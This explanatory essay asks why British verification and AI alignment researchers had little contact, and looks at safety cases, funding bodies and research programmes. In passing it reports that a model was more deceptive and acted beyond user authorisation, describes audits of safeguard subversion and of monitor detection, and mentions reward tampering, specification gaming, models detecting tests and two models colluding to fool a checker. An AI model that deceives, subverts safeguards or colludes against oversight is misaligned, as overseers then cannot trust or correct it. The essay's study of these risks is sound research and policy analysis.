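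No law appears to require a safety case, as York's engineers use the term, for a frontier model. Offshore oil operators in Britain, by contrast, have had to produce them under regulations made in 1992. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers released models and, in some cases, those used only internally. In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could eventually define what a safety case must contain.

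No independent body appears to have formally accepted or rejected a safety case for a frontier model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. But that was the company's own decision, and the reported reasons were the test results themselves.

Outside assessors are now getting closer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards alongside its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

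- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo's assessors can examine unreleased models, training data and flagged behaviour, so they have far more evidence than a reader of a published safety case would. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that these terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, which was to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI will still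 decide whether its models are safe enough to train and release, overseen by a committee of its own foundation's board.

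## Why the two fields had little contact

York's engineers and frontier AI researchers now debate safety cases in print. Before 2023, British verification and alignment researchers had few occasions for such debate. One possible reason is that verification methods did not suit alignment problems. Another is that the funders of verification wanted safe robots and vehicles. The two groups also published in different places, and some verification researchers may have doubted that general AI was near or dangerous.

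### Measuring the distance

Nobody appears to have counted how often verification and alignment researchers cite each other or write papers together. The closest measurement is of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) traced co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. Random pairing would give 50% if the camps were equal in size, and 83.1% only if one camp had about 91% of the researchers.

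The study provides little evidence about verification research because it sampled machine learning conferences, and verification researchers present much of their work at their own conferences, such as Computer Aided Verification. It would probably count any verification researchers in its sample as safety researchers, along with alignment researchers, so it would not show a gap between the two groups.

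In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what safety researchers study. They searched two large databases of academic papers for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term such as "AI" or "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risks each paper addresses.

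The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward signal, and included theoretical papers about containing a superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than work on extreme risk and continues a long tradition of engineering safety. Proof was already part of this research, since about 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, typically treating safety as a verification problem. Some used Lyapunov functions, like the one for the electricity grid.

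The breadth the reviewers found partly reflects their search terms. "Robust" has long been common in statistics, so it brings in many papers about noisy data, although the reviewers limited this problem by rejecting papers that showed no clear need for safe AI. The search also likely missed much British work on robots, because the terms did not include "verify" and a paper about a rational agent may not mention AI or machine learning. The reviewers also excluded papers specific to one application, which could rule out a proof about an aircraft or a vehicle platoon.

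The review also underrepresents alignment research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites central to parts of the field. Two papers can also fall into the same category even if neither author has heard of the other. The review shows that the fields worked on related problems, which makes their lack of contact more puzzling, but it doesn't measure how much contact they had.

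### Fisher's interview and the 2015 research agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, was one of the first organisations to specialise in alignment. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser questioned Fisher, then at Liverpool, about a paper Fisher had co-written in 2013, and asked whether a program with 100,000 rules would be any easier to understand than a network with 100,000 nodes.

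Fisher answered that the rules would remain fairly easy to read, but that verifying very large agents was likely to be infeasible. He therefore wanted to keep the rational agent "as small as possible", and hoped that 1,000 rules, or even 100, could replace those 100,000 nodes. Separate modules would draw up plans for the agent to choose between.

Muehlhauser also asked whether a logical agent could still be in charge of systems that approached human-like general reasoning, several decades in the future. Fisher thought it could. His group wanted to verify, for example, that there is at least an 80% chance that a robot will believe it has received a request and intend to answer it within half a minute. Such a property combines belief, intention, time and probability, and researchers had not yet studied such combinations in much detail.

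Alignment researchers would like to prove statements about what an AI system intends. Fisher and MIRI therefore shared a question, but Fisher's answer depended on a separate, readable agent, and companies have since built their most general systems without one.

In 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* included verification in both its short-term and long-term plans. Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the paper. Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, in the same city as Kwiatkowska's group. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the agenda.

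*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses a robot vacuum cleaner to make Cohn's point that a proof cannot show that its specification is right. If the requirement is to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot can meet it by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. By 2015, then, people in both fields understood this limit of proof.

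The long-term plan also requires a way to verify a system that rewrites itself, a problem that robot engineers had less reason to consider. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that everything the new version can prove is true. If both versions use the same axioms and rules, the old one has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false statement such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. The program therefore has to reject every successor whose axioms and rules are as strong as its own.

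Milner's LCF suggests a partial solution. The old program doesn't have to trust its successor if it checks every proof the successor produces, since checking a particular proof doesn't require a general proof that the rules are sound. However, the old checker then has to stay in place permanently, and the system can never improve its rules for checking proofs. This was a problem about proof systems, so researchers in both fields could have worked on it without verifying a neural network.

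A few people did work across the two fields. Fisher wrote a chapter with Russell. DeepMind had researchers working on provable robustness by 2018 and others writing about specification gaming by 2020. Joar Skalse, who proved the theorem about hackable rewards with colleagues, was at Oxford, where Alessandro Abate worked on verification. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple. But before that year, these contacts do not seem to have led to any large joint programme in Britain.

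### Did verification have anything to offer?

The two fields had sensible reasons for having little contact if verification methods were unsuitable for large language models. Nobody had a complete specification for such a model, and the networks were too large for the verification tools.

But many alignment problems did not involve language models. Skalse and colleagues' theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which PRISM's developers had worked with for years. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample includes many papers on training simulated agents, including some on constrained Markov decision processes and on enforcing strict limits while an agent learns. Verification researchers could have contributed to that work with their existing tools. They proved nothing about GPT-3 because their methods were unsuited to it, but that does not explain why so few of them worked on these smaller problems.

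### Who paid for the research

Funding explains more of this. EPSRC, the public body that funds engineering and physical sciences research in Britain, funded the Verifiable Autonomy project, which brought together Fisher's group at Liverpool, Alan Winfield's in Bristol and control engineers at Sheffield. The project's stated reason for seeking guarantees was that without them, engineers would not accept greater autonomy, regulators would not allow it and the public would not trust it. Such guarantees would matter most to people who build or license machines.

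Larger grants for similar purposes followed, including those for the national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and York's programme on assuring robots. A verification researcher who wanted to hire staff could apply for funding to work on drones, care robots or vehicles, so had little reason to propose a project on the goals of a hypothetical general AI.

The project's aims were nevertheless close to those of alignment research. The researchers planned to extend proofs to probability and time, as Fisher had told MIRI he hoped to do. They also planned to study how a machine might learn skills, plans and "potentially, goals", and how to verify such learning. Machines that learn their own goals are a central concern of alignment research. But the project also had to produce working demonstrators and assess whether verification was practical. Two of its researchers, Kamali and Dennis,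 worked on the platoon study, in which people wrote the agent's goals and plans by hand.

Alignment researchers relied more on philanthropists and AI companies. In 2024, for example, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million for research on aligning superhuman AI. One went to a team led by Philip Torr in Oxford's engineering department, with collaborators in computer science (University of Oxford, 2024). The money therefore reached people close to the verification groups but paid for work on interpreting the internal reasoning of language models.

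Researchers influence what funders support, which complicates the funding explanation. They write the proposals, review one another's applications and advise on future programmes. EPSRC may have paid for proofs about robots partly because verification researchers told it that robots were the best use of their methods. If so, the funding partly resulted from what the methods could do.

### Journals, forums and careers

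A verification lecturer who looked for work on AI safety would probably have used databases similar to those Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched, and so would have missed the forums where alignment researchers discussed their ideas. Even if a colleague had sent her a good forum post, replying would have done little for her chances of promotion. An alignment researcher who read mainly forums and machine learning papers would have missed much of the work on rational agents and safety cases.

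This probably made the separation last longer, but a shared conference would not necessarily have ended it. The safety and ethics researchers that Roytburg and Miller studied published at the same 12 conferences and still worked mostly within their own groups. In Britain, contact also grew without any obvious change in what universities reward. Once a large grant was available, researchers could justify the work to their departments in the usual way.

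### Did they doubt the danger?

Disbelief is harder to document, because people seldom write papers about problems they think unimportant. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, can put off researchers who care about safety but reject predictions of such threats. They describe the resulting atmosphere as "divisive and sometimes unhealthy". Their examples of unease with the existential framing include a 2023 comment from BCS, the professional body for British computing, that urged the prime minister to make ethics a priority at that year's AI safety summit. But that request does not imply that BCS doubted advanced AI could be dangerous.

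Russell, Dewey and Tegmark tried to answer the sceptics in 2015 by arguing that a modest amount of safety research was worthwhile even if general AI was unlikely to arrive soon, just as home insurance is worth buying when a fire is unlikely. They also pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A researcher who verified robots could accept the insurance argument and still see no reason to do the safety research herself, particularly if she thought delivery robots would injure people before general AI did.

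*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of AI and machine learning researchers, found that 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Only 3% said they were not at all familiar with AI safety. However, the survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who expected no danger from superintelligence could agree that this deserved more work. The two surveys may also have used different definitions, and neither reported separately on British verification groups.

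Verification researchers' own writing suggests interest rather than dismissal. The Verifiable Autonomy project's overview called it "frightening" that autonomous machines take control away from people, though it was discussing vehicles, robots and software expected within 20 years. Fisher was willing to discuss systems with something like human reasoning. These examples do not show that he or his colleagues feared an AI catastrophe, but they also do not support the idea that the whole group thought the subject ridiculous.

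A computer scientist can work on alignment without settling how dangerous AI might become. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford researcher known for work on systems of several interacting agents, wrote *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* with Manyika and Gan. The people who compare a language model's answers may be careless or dishonest, in which case the model learns from bad judgements. The paper looks for rules that give these people a reason to make an effort and report truthfully. Bad judgements are a problem whether or not a superintelligence ever arises.

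Disbelief therefore probably kept some people away, but the evidence that it did so in the British verification groups is thin.

### What changed when ARIA offered money

Each explanation predicts a different time for contact to increase:

| Explanation | When contact should have increased | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable methods | When tools could handle general-purpose systems | Verification groups joined ARIA's programme before this was possible |
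| Different funding | When a funder paid verification groups to work on advanced AI | Many joined once ARIA did so |
| Publishing and careers | When universities or conferences changed what they rewarded | Contact increased without an obvious change of this kind |
| Disbelief | When chatbots made general AI seem closer, from late 2022 | Contact increased soon afterwards, but so did funding |

The timing suggests that funding helps explain why the two fields had little contact. British universities lead 13 of the 22 theory projects in the ARIA programme that Ammann directs. Some of the project leaders come from programming theory or mathematics, but several had spent years on verification. The same set of grants included a project on learning-theoretic AI safety by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, so ARIA was paying people from both fields to contribute to one plan.

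However, the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes the comparison less clear, because it changed many people's expectations about AI and made governments more willing to fund safety. A researcher who joined ARIA's programme in 2024 may have wanted the grant, become more worried about AI, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

ARIA asked for mathematical languages for models, specifications and proof certificates, and many of the British teams were already experts in these. Nobuko Yoshida and David Parker's later project, for example, uses PRISM to analyse AI systems that manage business processes, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The researchers did not have to give up their methods or start writing for alignment forums. The best explanation for their arrival is that a funder worried about advanced AI offered to pay for work they already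 knew how to do.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a useful comparison because it invited researchers from any discipline. The institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two goals, which are to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Verification suits the first goal well, since a proven limit can hold regardless of what a system tries to do.

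The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. ARIA also backed it. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

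Six of the 60 projects give an idea of the range:

| Lead institution | Subject |
|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them |
| Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives for controlling AI, using methods from economics |
| Stanford | Making the results of training easier to predict |
| Stanford | A mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system |
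| Stanford | The data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them |

The institute announced the first three, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the next two, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes the last. None of the six is led by a British verification group. But these are only the projects that the institute or the winners' institutions chose to publicise, so they do not show how many of the other 54 went to such groups. In a separate grant scheme, the AI Security Institute supported a team at Oxford working on how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers, so the institute had some interest in this kind of work.

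In statements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the search for "provable guarantees". Lincoln refers in particular to protocols, the procedures that people and AI systems follow. A proof about a protocol can be very different from a proof about a robot or a neural network.

Suppose the hospital's model outputs a total cost for 1,024 orders, and a second model flags the total as wrong. The first model must then give a subtotal for each half of the orders. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the second model flags one half as containing an error. They repeat this until one order is left, which takes ten rounds, and a clerk then checks that order's invoice. This lets the clerk catch any false total without adding up 1,024 invoices or knowing how either model works.

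The guarantee depends on the second model having the right figures and exposing the error. If the two models cooperate to deceive the clerk, the guarantee fails. Such proofs come from cryptography and computational complexity theory, whose researchers have their own methods and conferences. An alignment researcher who wants mathematical guarantees may therefore turn to those fields and have no reason to use PRISM or talk to someone at York.

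Judging by the two funds, money helps most when the research question fits what a group already does. ARIA's original plan closely matched the verification groups' existing work. The Alignment Project's questions were also open to economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers, so its 60 grants may not bring much more contact with verification researchers.

### After ARIA's change of target

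ARIA's programme now concentrates on AI agents that write proofs about software and other critical systems. Verification researchers can contribute without studying what an AI intends or whether training has given it the wrong goal. The grants still connect the fields because concern about powerful AI motivates the programme, but much of the technical work is now the kind verification researchers did before.

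This gives some support to the view that methods mattered. The programme had money and people from both fields, but it still moved towards software, where exact specifications are much easier to write. However, ARIA changed direction because of timing and politics, before anyone had tested the original plan, so the change is only weak evidence about the methods.

Four of the 13 theory projects led by British universities have closed, as has Kosoy's. They may have finished their work, so the closures do not show that the researchers lost interest. But some of the people ARIA brought together will now need other reasons to keep working on the same problems, and the whole programme is due to end in 2027.

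Researchers cannot rely on the Alignment Project to replace it. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. If researchers from the two fields keep publishing together after their current grants end, funding alone will no longer explain their contact.
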